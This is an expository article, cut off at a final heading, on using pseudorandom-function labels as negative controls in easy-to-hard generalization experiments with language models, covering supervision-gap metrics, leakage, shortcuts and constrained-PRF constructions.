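# Negative controls for easy-to-hard generalization experiments, using tasks on which generalization should fail

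## Easy-to-hard experiments and why they need a negative control

Easy-to-hard generalization means good performance on hard problems after training only on easy, reliably labeled ones. It interests researchers because the usual methods for training language models depend on human judgment. People write correct answers or rank the model's answers, and training moves the model toward what they approved. These methods lack reliable training data when people cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, too much for any reviewer to judge reliably. If training on easy problems carried over to hard ones, nobody would have to label the hard ones.

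An easy-to-hard experiment can succeed for reasons other than generalization from the easy examples. A negative control, also called a placebo condition, repeats an experiment under conditions where the effect should be absent. Here, that means running the same training and test on a task where the easy examples cannot help with the hard ones. One such task takes its labels from a pseudorandom function, a keyed function that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random function without the key.

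### The standard experiment

An experimenter needs correct answers to the hard problems to grade the test, so the experiments cannot use problems that people are unable to solve. Instead, they use questions that people have already answered, sorted by difficulty. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Rate the difficulty of every question in a dataset, for instance by school grade or by the number of reasoning steps in a worked solution.
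2. Keep the easiest questions for training and the hardest for testing, and leave out the middle.
3. Train a pretrained language model on easy questions with their correct answers.
4. Measure its accuracy on the hard questions.
5. Give the same hard questions to the model without any training (the floor) and to a copy trained on an equal number of other hard questions with correct answers (the ceiling).

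What matters is where the easy-trained model lands between floor and ceiling. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, express this as the supervision gap recovered (SGR), with every accuracy taken on hard questions:

SGR = (easy-trained − untrained) ÷ (hard-trained − untrained)

At 100%, easy labels taught the model as much as hard labels did. At 0%, the easy training achieved nothing.

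Burns and colleagues work on a neighboring problem. A strong model learns from labels that a weaker model has produced, mistakes included, with the weaker model standing in for the human supervisor. Weak supervisors naturally tend to be right on easy examples and wrong on hard ones, which is what connects the two problems. Their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), uses the weak model's own accuracy as the floor:

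PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak)

Weak-to-strong accuracy is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and the ceiling is its accuracy after training on correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the ceiling. Adding a training term that encourages confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

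The choice of floor can change the conclusion. Suppose a strong model scores 60% on hard questions with no training and 70% after training on correct hard labels, while a weak model scores 50%. If the strong model reaches 68% with the limited supervision available, SGR is 8/10, or 80%, and PGR is 18/20, or 90%. If it reaches only 58%, PGR is still 40%, but SGR is −20%, because the model would have done better with no training. Burns and colleagues saw such drops on chess puzzles, where some strong models trained by much weaker supervisors scored lower than the same models untrained.

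### An optimistic result and its error bars

Hase and colleagues ran the experiment on four public question sets with open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained in three ways: by placing eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, by fitting a simple linear classifier to the model's internal states, and by adjusting a small set of added weights. The last two used 160 training questions. Their main finding was that easy data usually recovers 70% to 100% of the supervision gap. The table gives the hard-test results for their main model, Llama-2-70b, with solved examples in the prompt.

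| Dataset | Easy versus hard | Hard test questions | SGR, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | grades 3–5 vs. grade 8 | 1,588 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics subset) | high school vs. college | 603 | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no trivia) | 1–2 vs. 4–5 reasoning steps | 427 | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8k (arithmetic word problems) | 2–3 vs. 6–11 reasoning steps | 333 | 79% ± 60 |

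Only the ARC figure is precise. The StrategyQA interval includes zero, and the MMLU interval runs from 38% to 156%. The imprecision is partly due to the SGR being a ratio with a small denominator. Across the whole MMLU subset, ten randomly chosen examples raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8%, so the gap to recover is under nine points, and a few points of sampling error change the SGR substantially. Results over questions of all difficulties have larger samples and narrower intervals, and they are also favorable.

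When Hase and colleagues tested on college science questions, SGR fell from 74% with eighth-grade training questions to 57% with third-grade ones. On MMLU, training on easy labels outperformed training on hard labels once 10% of the easy labels were wrong, assuming hard labels are wrong twice as often.

They also tested a rival explanation, that a handful of examples merely shows the model what an answer should look like, by writing prompts with trivially simple questions in the same format. Accuracy on hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format alone could not account for the results. This test is close to a negative control, but it addresses only one alternative explanation. They ran it on MMLU and StrategyQA but not on GSM8k, where the gain from untrained to trained is by far the largest, from 4.8% to 56.2% over all difficulties.

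### How the picture has changed

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, defined difficulty by what models get wrong and reached a much less favorable answer. For each of six datasets they collected the published results of between 4,354 and 5,870 language models, then estimated difficulty with item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardized school tests. In the version they used, each model *j* has an ability θ<sub>j</sub>, each question *i* has a difficulty β<sub>i</sub>, and

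P(model *j* answers question *i* correctly) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>j</sub> − β<sub>i</sub>)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. They estimated all the abilities and difficulties together, ranked the questions by difficulty, and split the ranking into ten equal bins. They then fine-tuned each of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested it on the other nine.

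Gains were concentrated near the training bin and shrank with distance, and scores sometimes fell below their level before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighboring bins but deteriorated quickly in the harder half. Training on any bin produced almost no gain on ARC. On GSM8k, the Qwen models improved moderately across bins, while the Llama models mostly did not.

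Part of the disagreement comes from how "hard" is defined. Most human measures of difficulty correlate only weakly with the model-based ranking. The number of reasoning steps in GSM8k correlates fairly well (0.49), but answer length in MMLU-Pro correlates negatively (−0.28). One third-grade question, about a ball pushed in the direction it is already rolling, was in the hardest bin. A "hard" set chosen by school grade may therefore contain many questions that are easy for models, and good scores on it would be weak evidence of generalization across a real jump in difficulty.

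The later study does not simply overturn the earlier one, though. Kordi and colleagues compared only with the untrained model, not with a ceiling, so a gain of zero on ARC could mean either that easy data failed or that no training data would have helped. Their models were already tuned to follow instructions, whereas the main model in the 2024 study was only pretrained and had more to gain from a few examples. Some of their bins were also small, with about 75 questions each for MuSR, the smallest of the six datasets. They saw no meaningful learning on two other datasets with 55 questions per bin and left those out of the main results.

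Work from 2026 suggests that the training method is another cause. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 of the simpler problems in a planning dataset. The models improved on more complex problems after reinforcement learning and after fine-tuning on worked reasoning, but not after fine-tuning on answers alone. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) covers on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own output. Students trained on grade-school problems and students trained on very hard mathematics scored within two points of each other on average, and both generally scored below students trained on problems of mixed difficulty.

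Easy-to-hard generalization is real but not universal. Its size depends on the difficulty measure, the distance between training and test, the training method and the baseline. Because results vary this much with the set-up, it is important to know how much of a good score the set-up could produce by itself.

### Negative controls in epidemiology

Epidemiologists face a similar problem, and the most useful definition of a negative control comes from a 2010 article in *Epidemiology* by Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen. They borrowed the idea from laboratory scientists, who routinely repeat an experiment without its key ingredient and check that nothing happens.

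One of their examples concerns influenza vaccination in older people. Observational studies had found that vaccinated people were much less likely to die or to be hospitalized with pneumonia. Lisa Jackson and colleagues tested whether the vaccine was the cause by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people where it could have no effect, in the months before influenza began to circulate and in hospital admissions for injury. The vaccinated group did better there too. Healthier people were probably more likely to get vaccinated, which must have inflated the apparent benefit during the influenza season as well.

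Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, restate the definition as two conditions, and a valid control must meet both:

- The effect under study is absent. Vaccination does not cause or prevent injuries.
- The same sources of bias are present. Whatever makes vaccinated people healthier to begin with also affects how often they are injured.

A clean result on the control is uninformative unless the control shares the main experiment's bias, because otherwise it could not have detected that bias. Even a well-chosen control can mislead. *Negative controls*, an article on the method's caveats, points out that a spurious association can come from measurement error or participant selection, as well as from the bias the researchers had in mind, and that two opposing biases can cancel and produce a falsely reassuring null result.

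In an easy-to-hard experiment, the "treatment" is training on easy labels and the "outcome" is accuracy on hard questions. The negative control must make any generalization from easy to hard impossible while leaving the model, training code, data handling and grading unchanged.

### Shortcuts and leakage

A shortcut is a feature that lets a model predict the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, show how much such features can affect accuracy. They paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8k problem and added a remark to one of the two, chosen at random, saying that a character agreed with it. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most of the methods they tried, which included an easy-to-hard method trained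 on statements comparing the size of two numbers. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

In that experiment, the remark was unrelated to correctness, so following it visibly lowered the score. In a dataset where the agreeable character was usually right, the same tendency would have raised the score and looked like success. Canavan and colleagues suspect that earlier evaluations were overoptimistic for reasons like this, and also because the test sets left out questions that a model cannot answer.

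Sorting questions by difficulty can itself create a shortcut. Hase and colleagues dropped answer length as a difficulty measure for StrategyQA because it would have cleanly separated the questions answered "no" from those answered "yes". Every question in the hard set would have had the same answer, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%.

Leakage is any route by which information about the test answers reaches the model or the people tuning it. The most familiar route is pretraining on enormous collections of web text. Hase and colleagues could not verify that their test questions were missing from the pretraining data, and one of their models, Qwen-72b, appeared to have been trained on StrategyQA. Leakage could affect their central result. If a model has memorized the hard answers and needs only a few solved examples to recite them, easy examples would work about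 as well as hard ones, and SGR would be near 100%. Comparing floor and ceiling cannot distinguish this from real generalization.

Leakage through researchers' decisions is less dramatic and probably more common. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the true labels many times during development, so they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Hase and colleagues chose the length limit for a model's written reasoning by looking at accuracy on the hard test questions. They disclosed this choice, and it was most likely harmless, but it let test answers influence the experiment.

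### What success on a control can mean

Suppose a model trained on the easy items of a control task with pseudorandom labels scores above chance level (the accuracy expected from guessing, given the label proportions) on the hard items. If the margin is too large to be luck, three possible explanations remain.

A model may score above chance on the control because the hard labels, or the key that generates them, leaked to the model or to someone tuning it. The measurement may also be faulty. The grading program may accept wrong answers, or the experimenter may have assumed a chance level of 50% when 60% of the labels are the same. Either way, the control has revealed a fault that could also be inflating the score in the real experiment.

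The remaining explanation is that the hardness assumption is false. The guarantee behind a pseudorandom function depends on the unproved assumption that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem, and the model may have found a way to solve it. The high score on the control would then be no evidence of a fault in the original experiment, just as fewer falls among people vaccinated against influenza would be no evidence of a faulty study if the vaccine really did prevent falls.

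## What a pseudorandom function guarantees about learning

A pseudorandom function (PRF) is a family of functions, one for each key. F<sub>k</sub>(x) is the yes/no label that key *k* gives to input *x*. The algorithm that computes F is public, and only the key is secret. Anyone who holds the key can compute a label quickly, and the same input always gets the same label. With 128-bit keys, the family has 2<sup>128</sup> members, a tiny share of all the possible ways to label inputs, but no efficient algorithm can tell a randomly chosen member from a function chosen at random out of all the possibilities.

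### The distinguishing game

Cryptographers make "tell from" exact with a game between a challenger and an algorithm called the distinguisher.

1. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, it draws a random key and answers all queries with F<sub>k</sub>. On tails, it answers with a truly random function: each new input gets a fresh coin toss as its label, and a repeated input gets the same label as before.
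2. The distinguisher submits inputs and receives their labels. It may choose each input in light of the earlier answers.
3. The distinguisher accepts (its guess is the PRF) or rejects (its guess is the random function).

Its advantage measures how much its behavior differs between the two cases:

advantage = P(accepts, given the PRF) − P(accepts, given the random function)

The advantage equals twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one, so it is 0 for blind guessing, 0.02 for a distinguisher that is right 51% of the time, and 1 for one that is always right. F is a PRF if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length *n*. "Negligible" means that, for every constant *c*, the advantage is below 1/n<sup>c</sup> once *n* is large enough.

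### Why successful learning would break a PRF

If a learner predicts unseen labels better than chance, we can turn it into a distinguisher. Here "learner" means the whole training procedure, from labeled examples to finished model. Suppose that when the labels come from F<sub>k</sub>, the finished model correctly labels at least a fraction 1/2 + γ of the hard inputs, none of which were in the training data. The distinguisher then works as follows.

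1. Submit the easy inputs, collect their labels and train the learner on them.
2. Draw *m* different hard inputs at random, all absent from the training data, and collect their labels.
3. Accept if the model's accuracy on those *m* inputs is above 1/2 + γ/2.

If the challenger is using a random function, the *m* labels are fresh coin tosses that have nothing to do with the training data. The model's expected accuracy is exactly 1/2, however clever the learner. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of random trials strays from its expected value, puts the probability of wrongly accepting at no more than exp(−mγ²/2). If the challenger is using the PRF, the expected accuracy is at least 1/2 + γ, and the same inequality gives the same bound on wrongly rejecting. Therefore

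advantage ≥ 1 − 2exp(−mγ²/2)

For example, on a test of 4,000 hard inputs, guessing gets about 2,000 right and a learner with a five-point edge (γ = 0.05) gets about 2,200. The distinguisher accepts if more than 2,100 are right. The exponent mγ²/2 is 5, so the advantage is at least 1 − 2e<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.987. An exact calculation gives more than 0.998. With a one-point edge, the same bound requires 100,000 test inputs. A learner that achieves the five-point edge in only one run out of ten still yields an advantage of about 0.09, which is far from negligible.

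The distinguisher requires one training run plus *m* predictions, so an efficient learner gives an efficient distinguisher. If F is a PRF, no such distinguisher exists, so no such learner exists either.

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, traces this argument to the 1984 paper in which Leslie Valiant founded the modern theory of efficient learning. In that theory, training and test examples normally come from the same distribution, whereas easy-to-hard experiments deliberately use different ones. The argument still holds because it requires only that the test inputs be new, however much they differ from the training inputs.

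### Shortcuts and pretraining

The distinguisher runs the learner without examining how it works, so the result applies to every efficient method of prediction. If longer questions tended to get the label "yes", for example, a program that counted characters would predict labels better than chance and would therefore be a distinguisher. The same goes for punctuation, topic, an agreeable remark at the end of a solution, or a combination of features that nobody has thought of. PRF labels exclude every shortcut that an efficient algorithm could find in the text of the questions, and the experimenter does not have to list them.

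The guarantee can cover a pretrained language model, even though no one fully understands what the model already knows. Cryptographers allow for prior knowledge by giving the attacker an "advice string", a block of information prepared in advance. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of this kind, in which the advice can be anything whose length is polynomial in the key length. Pretrained weights count as advice in this sense. The experimenter should draw the key after pretraining ends, because the weights may encode everything ever published about attacking F but cannot contain information about a key that didn't exist yet. An older key gives much weaker protection, especially if someone has posted the labeled questions online, because a later model may have been trained on them.

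### Why selected examples need the stronger guarantee

In the game above, the distinguisher chooses its inputs. A weak PRF only has to be secure against a distinguisher that receives randomly drawn inputs with their labels. This difference matters here because the experimenter selects the easy examples, so they are never a random sample.

A weak PRF is guaranteed to look random only on random inputs, so easy inputs can reveal its key. Suppose a function on 128-bit strings behaves like F<sub>k</sub>, except that when an input begins with 64 zeros, it returns one bit of the key, selected by the input's last seven bits. A random input begins with 64 zeros once in 2<sup>64</sup> draws, so a million random examples will almost certainly reveal none of the key, and the function is still a weak PRF. But if the inputs are numbers and the experimenter calls small numbers "easy", every easy input begins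 with 64 zeros, and 128 of them can reveal the whole key.

Less contrived functions have the same weakness. In the noisy parity problem, a label records whether a secret subset of the input's bits contains an odd number of ones, and a fixed share of the labels, say 10%, are wrong. Servedio reports that the fastest known algorithm for random examples takes 2<sup>O(n/log n)</sup> steps on *n*-bit inputs, which is infeasible for large *n*. The problem is easy if the learner can choose the inputs, because it can change one bit of an input and compare the two labels. The labels differ 82% of the time if the bit belongs to the secret subset and 18% of the time if it doesn't, so a few dozen such pairs per bit are enough to tell which bits belong. An easy set containing many near-copies of the same question could supply those pairs by accident.

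The distinction also affects public-key cryptography, the other classic source of unlearnable functions. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used it to prove hardness of learning. In one version of the RSA cryptosystem, anyone can encrypt a number *x* by computing x³ mod N, where N is the product of two secret primes. Decrypting means finding the cube root, which is believed to be infeasible without the primes. But an eavesdropper can produce any number of solved examples by encrypting numbers herself. With the toy value N = 55, she encrypts 7 to get 343 mod 55 = 13, so she knows that 13 decrypts to 7. If decryption were learnable from such examples, she could train a model on them and read other people's messages.

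Her examples are effectively random, though, because she chooses the answer and takes whatever question comes out. She cannot pick a number and ask for its decryption, so the basic argument covers only learning from random examples. Servedio explains that Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov later extended it to learners that choose their inputs, using cryptosystems that stay secure when an attacker can have messages of her choice decrypted.

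A control built on a full PRF avoids the problem because the distinguisher in the full game can submit any easy set. The guarantee therefore holds for every efficient selection rule that does not use the key or the hard labels.

### A short rule that nobody can learn

The amount of computation required is the only obstacle to learning PRF labels. The rule behind them is short, consisting of a modest program and a 128-bit key, and the training data contains enough information to identify the key. Each label rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. Hase and colleagues used 160 training questions in two of their three methods, and after that many labels the expected number of wrong keys that still fit is 2<sup>128</sup> ÷ 2<sup>160</sup>, or about one four-billionth. A learner with unlimited computing power could therefore try every key, keep the one that fits and score 100% on the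 hard questions.

Learning fails even though a neural network could represent the rule. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold proved that circuits only five layers deep can compute PRFs, assuming that factoring certain large numbers is hard. The circuits consist of majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1 and closely resemble the simplest artificial neurons. A small network with the right weights would label every hard question correctly, but no efficient training procedure can find those weights from examples.

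Finzi and colleagues give a way to quantify the gap between having a short description and being learnable. They consider all the programs that can assign probabilities to data within a time limit *T*, and pick the program P that minimizes a total description length:

length of P + expected value of log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ P(data))

The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, meaning the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. The second term is then the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable to that observer.

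Their theorem concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin tosses. A PRF provides one: fix a list of questions, use the key as the seed, and write down the labels in order. For a generator with a *k*-bit seed, *n* bits of output and a maximum distinguishing advantage of ε, the theorem states that for polynomial-time observers

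n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c  
epiplexity ≤ c + nε

where *c* is a small constant that does not depend on *n*. Consider a million labels from a 128-bit key. Their ordinary entropy, which ignores the cost of computation, is at most 128 bits, because the key determines everything. Their time-bounded entropy is almost exactly a million bits, and their epiplexity is close to the constant. To an observer without the key, the labels are nearly all noise.

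Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity roughly as the area under a model's loss curve above its final level, where loss measures prediction error. A model that sees a stream of new questions with PRF labels should soon settle at a loss of one bit per label, the same as random guessing, so this area should be small. If the model sees the same questions repeatedly, its training loss can still fall to zero because it can memorize the answers. It can therefore score perfectly on the easy set and remain at chance on the hard one.

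### The assumption behind the proof

The common claim that PRF labels are "provably" unlearnable rests on a conditional proof. If F is a PRF, then no efficient learner beats chance, but no one has proved that any PRF exists.

Such a proof would settle whether P equals NP, a major open problem in computer science. Roughly, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. A proposed key can be checked quickly by recomputing the training labels, so if P equaled NP, finding the key would also be quick. Servedio points out more generally that P = NP would allow efficient learning of every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute. Results about unlearnability must therefore assume at least that P and NP differ.

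Worst-case hardness is not enough for a PRF, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy in typical ones, and a PRF must be hard to predict for a randomly drawn key. The usual assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on random inputs. Cryptographers know how to build a PRF from any one-way function. Everyday software uses faster PRFs that aren't derived this way, and people trust them because years of attacks have failed.

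Assumptions of this type sometimes fail. In 2014, Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz based several hardness-of-learning results on a new conjecture about random logic puzzles, and an efficient algorithm soon refuted it. Later work recovered many of the results from more standard assumptions.

An experimenter can avoid the issue by tossing a fair coin for each question and storing the results in a table. The labels then follow no rule, and the number of correct answers on unseen questions has exactly the same distribution as the number of heads in that many tosses. This would hold even if P equaled NP, and even for a learner with unlimited computing power. In a control experiment, the true-random arm uses such a table, filled from a physical source of randomness, and the keyed-label arm labels the same questions with a PRF.

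The experimenter must store and protect the whole table of coin tosses, whereas a 16-byte key can label any question on demand, including one written halfway through the experiment. PRF labels also resemble real tasks more closely than coin tosses do, because a correct rule exists and could in principle be found. Running both arms also tests F. If the two runs are otherwise identical and the model reliably does better on the keyed labels, the experiment is a distinguisher, and F is not behaving like a PRF.

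### From polynomial time to actual computers

The definition of a PRF is asymptotic. It describes what happens as keys grow without limit, so strictly speaking it implies nothing about a particular training run with a 128-bit key. For fixed key sizes, cryptographers use concrete security. A function is (t, q, ε)-secure if no algorithm that performs at most t operations and sees at most q labels has an advantage greater than ε.

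Trying every key always works, so key search sets an upper limit on security. The largest known training runs are a sensible yardstick for how much computation an attacker might use. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. More recently, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times numbers, based on Epoch AI's estimates, that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10<sup>27</sup>. The table shows how many runs of 10<sup>27</sup> operations it would take to try every key if one operation were enough to test a key. This assumption favors the attacker, because a real test takes hundreds of operations or more.

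| Key length | Number of keys | Training runs needed to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.000000000000001 |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.00000002 |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.001 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 340 billion |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10<sup>77</sup> | 10<sup>50</sup> |

A control with a 40-bit or 64-bit key would be unsound, since a search could find the key with a small fraction of the computation used to train a frontier model. With a 128-bit key, an entire training run's computation spent guessing keys would have about a 1 in 340 billion chance of finding it. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. If that growth continued, a single run would reach 2<sup>128</sup> operations in 15 to 19 years. A longer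 key adds almost no computation to the task, so there is little reason to use a short one.

These numbers depend on another hardness assumption, that no method is much faster than key search. A flaw in the design of F could make a much faster attack possible, and a longer key would not necessarily help. If key search is the best attack, the earlier argument limits learning too. Given enough hard inputs to test on (24,000 are plenty to detect a five-point edge over chance), the probability that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations produces a model with a true accuracy of 55% is also about one in several hundred billion.

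Real test sets are smaller, so a model can score above chance by luck. On 400 hard questions with labels set by fair coin tosses, a model that has learned nothing scores 55% or more about 2.6% of the time. A larger test set makes such scores less likely, while a longer key has no effect on them.

The guarantee also covers only the function, and the rest of the experiment can break its assumptions. First, the test inputs must be new. If a question appears word for word in both the easy and the hard set, the PRF gives both copies the same label, and a model can memorize it. Second, labels must reach the learner only through the training examples. This fails if the hard questions are in a file sorted by label and the model can see their order. Third, the choice of hard questions must not depend on their labels. An experimenter who discards "ambiguous" questions after looking at the answers may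 leave more of one label than the other, which raises the chance level above 50% however strong the PRF is.

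## Building an easy class and a hard class

Without the key, the labels a PRF assigns to unseen inputs are all equally hard to predict, whether the input is a third-grade question or a college question. Sorting the inputs therefore can't produce the easy and hard classes that an easy-to-hard experiment needs, and the experimenter has to make one class easier by design.

### Why one family of instances has no large easy part

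For many cryptographic problems, an experimenter cannot get an easy class by picking out the simpler instances, because the problems are random self-reducible. In *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, Feigenbaum and Fortnow call a function random self-reducible if, roughly, its value at any given instance can be computed in polynomial time from its values at one or more random instances. The distribution of each random instance may depend only on the length of the original instance, and the method must give the right answer at least three quarters of the time.

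Cube roots in the RSA cryptosystem have this property. Suppose an eavesdropper wants the cube root of 13 modulo N, with the toy modulus N = 55.

1. She picks a random number *r*, say 2, and cubes it to get 8.
2. She multiplies 13 by 8 to get 104, which is 49 mod 55. Because *r* is random, so is the new number, whatever number she started from.
3. She obtains the cube root of 49, which is 14.
4. She divides 14 by *r* and gets 7, the cube root of 13.

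Suppose that, for a modulus of realistic size, a model could find cube roots for just 1% of numbers. Anyone could then disguise a given number with a fresh *r*, submit it to the model, check the answer by cubing it, and try again with a new *r* after a failure. The chance of failing 500 times in a row is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. Solving 1% of the numbers would therefore be enough to make the whole family easy, so a hard family can't contain an easy 1%.

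A much smaller easy part can consist of the perfect cubes below N, whose roots can be found with ordinary arithmetic. With a 2,048-bit modulus, about one number in 2<sup>1365</sup> is a perfect cube. An experimenter could fill an easy class with these numbers, but a model would learn only ordinary cube roots from them, which don't help with the rest.

This argument applies within a single modulus, and other moduli, such as 55, can be easy. Some important problems may not be random self-reducible. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP, have no random self-reduction that picks all its random instances in advance, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Most researchers believe that this hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, has infinitely many distinct levels and so doesn't collapse. A control built from logic puzzles could therefore contain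 a large share of easy instances by accident.

A PRF needs no self-reduction, because the distinguishing game gives the same result. If a learner beat chance on some recognizable tenth of the inputs, a distinguisher could tell the PRF from a random function by testing the learner on that tenth alone.

### One key, inputs split in two

The split with the strongest guarantee uses a pseudorandom function (PRF) from *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1984), which showed how to build PRFs from one-way functions. The construction is a binary tree, and it needs only a pseudorandom generator G that doubles the length of its seed. G<sub>0</sub>(seed) is the left half of G's output and G<sub>1</sub>(seed) is the right half. The root holds the key *k*, its two children are G<sub>0</sub>(*k*) and G<sub>1</sub>(*k*), and each child produces its own children in the same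 way. The input bits give the path down from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right. The value at the end of the path is the output, and its first bit can serve as a yes/no label.

With three-bit inputs the tree has eight leaves.

| Easy input | Value | Hard input | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | G<sub>0</sub>(G<sub>0</sub>(G<sub>0</sub>(k))) | 100 | G<sub>0</sub>(G<sub>0</sub>(G<sub>1</sub>(k))) |
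| 001 | G<sub>1</sub>(G<sub>0</sub>(G<sub>0</sub>(k))) | 101 | G<sub>1</sub>(G<sub>0</sub>(G<sub>1</sub>(k))) |
| 010 | G<sub>0</sub>(G<sub>1</sub>(G<sub>0</sub>(k))) | 110 | G<sub>0</sub>(G<sub>1</sub>(G<sub>1</sub>(k))) |
| 011 | G<sub>1</sub>(G<sub>1</sub>(G<sub>0</sub>(k))) | 111 | G<sub>1</sub>(G<sub>1</sub>(G<sub>1</sub>(k))) |

Every value in the easy half is computed from G<sub>0</sub>(k), so anyone who has that string can compute all four easy labels. The string is a constrained key, meaning a key that computes a PRF on one part of its inputs and reveals nothing about its values on the rest. Three groups introduced the idea independently at about the same time. *Constrained Pseudorandom Functions and Their Applications* (Boneh and Waters, 2013) introduced the name used here. *Functional Signatures and Pseudorandom Functions* (Boyle, Goldwasser and Ivan) uses the term "functional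 PRFs", and *Delegatable Pseudorandom Functions and Applications* (Kiayias, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2013) uses "delegatable PRFs".

Boneh and Waters extend the distinguishing game to define security. The attacker may request labels for chosen inputs and constrained keys for chosen sets of inputs. It then receives either the true label or a random one for an input that none of those requests covered. The function is secure if the attacker has only a negligible advantage in telling which it received. The tree passes this test for the split above, for the following reasons.

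1. The key *k* is random and secret, and the tree uses it only to compute G<sub>0</sub>(k) and G<sub>1</sub>(k). By the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no efficient algorithm can tell this pair from two independent random strings, *a* and *b*.
2. Put *a* and *b* in place of the pair. The program for the easy half is now *a*, and all the hard labels come from *b*, which has no connection with *a*.
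3. The string *b* is then a fresh random key for a smaller tree, so without *b* the hard labels look like coin tosses.

To use the tree with real questions, the experimenter hashes each question to 256 bits and puts a 0 in front if the question is easy or a 1 if it is hard. They can give the model labeled easy questions, and can also give it the constrained key with instructions for computing G. A model that can run code could then label every easy question correctly but would still have to guess on the hard ones. Because of the extra bit, a question that appears in both classes by mistake gets two unrelated labels, so memorizing one doesn't help with the other.

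In *Aggregate Pseudorandom Functions and Connections to Learning*, Cohen, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2015) state that even a learner that can request working programs for parts of the input space cannot learn a constrained PRF on the rest. This answers the objection that the model saw too few easy examples, because a learner with the constrained key can compute all 2<sup>256</sup> of them.

The proof loses a small amount of security. Let ε be the largest advantage that an efficient algorithm can have against G. In the version in Bogdanov and Rosen's *Pseudorandom Functions*, each level of the tree increases the attacker's advantage by at most ε times the number of labels the attacker sees. For 257 levels and 10,000 questions, the total is at most about 2.6 million times ε, a loss of about 21 bits of security. A 256-bit key leaves ample room for that.

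Fuchsbauer, Konstantinov and colleagues (2014) point out that the early proofs are also limited to selective security, in which the attacker must commit to its choices before the game begins. Boneh and Waters avoid this restriction by guessing the attacker's target in advance, but this greatly weakens the bound when inputs are long. Selective security is enough for a negative control as long as the experimenter fixes the split before drawing the key.

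The easy class doesn't have to be half of the tree. Kiayias and colleagues built keys for ranges of inputs, and the size of such a key grows only with the logarithm of the range. If the three-bit inputs are difficulty ranks from 0 to 7 and the easy ones are 0 to 4, two nodes are enough: the node for prefix 0, which covers ranks 0 to 3, and the leaf 100, which is rank 4. Boyle and colleagues also describe punctured keys, which work everywhere except at one input. To puncture the tree at 101, the experimenter releases the nodes for 0, 11 and 100, which cover the other seven leaves. Puncturing a 257-level tree at 500 hard questions takes at most about four megabytes of node values. *Constraining Pseudorandom Functions Privately*, by Boneh, Lewi and Wu, points out that a punctured key of this type reveals which input is missing. That rarely matters here, because only the labels of the hard questions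 are secret.

*Key-Homomorphic Constrained Pseudorandom Functions*, by Banerjee, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, warns of a simple attack on the tree when someone releases single outputs alongside prefix keys. If inputs vary in length, for example, the full output for the short input 10 is also the constrained key for 100 and 101. Hashing every question to the same length removes this problem.

A more basic weakness is that the easy half is easy only for a model that has the constrained key and can use it. Computing a label takes hundreds of exact steps, so a model without a code interpreter will probably fail on the easy half too, which would leave the experiment without an easy class.

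### Real questions with keyed labels

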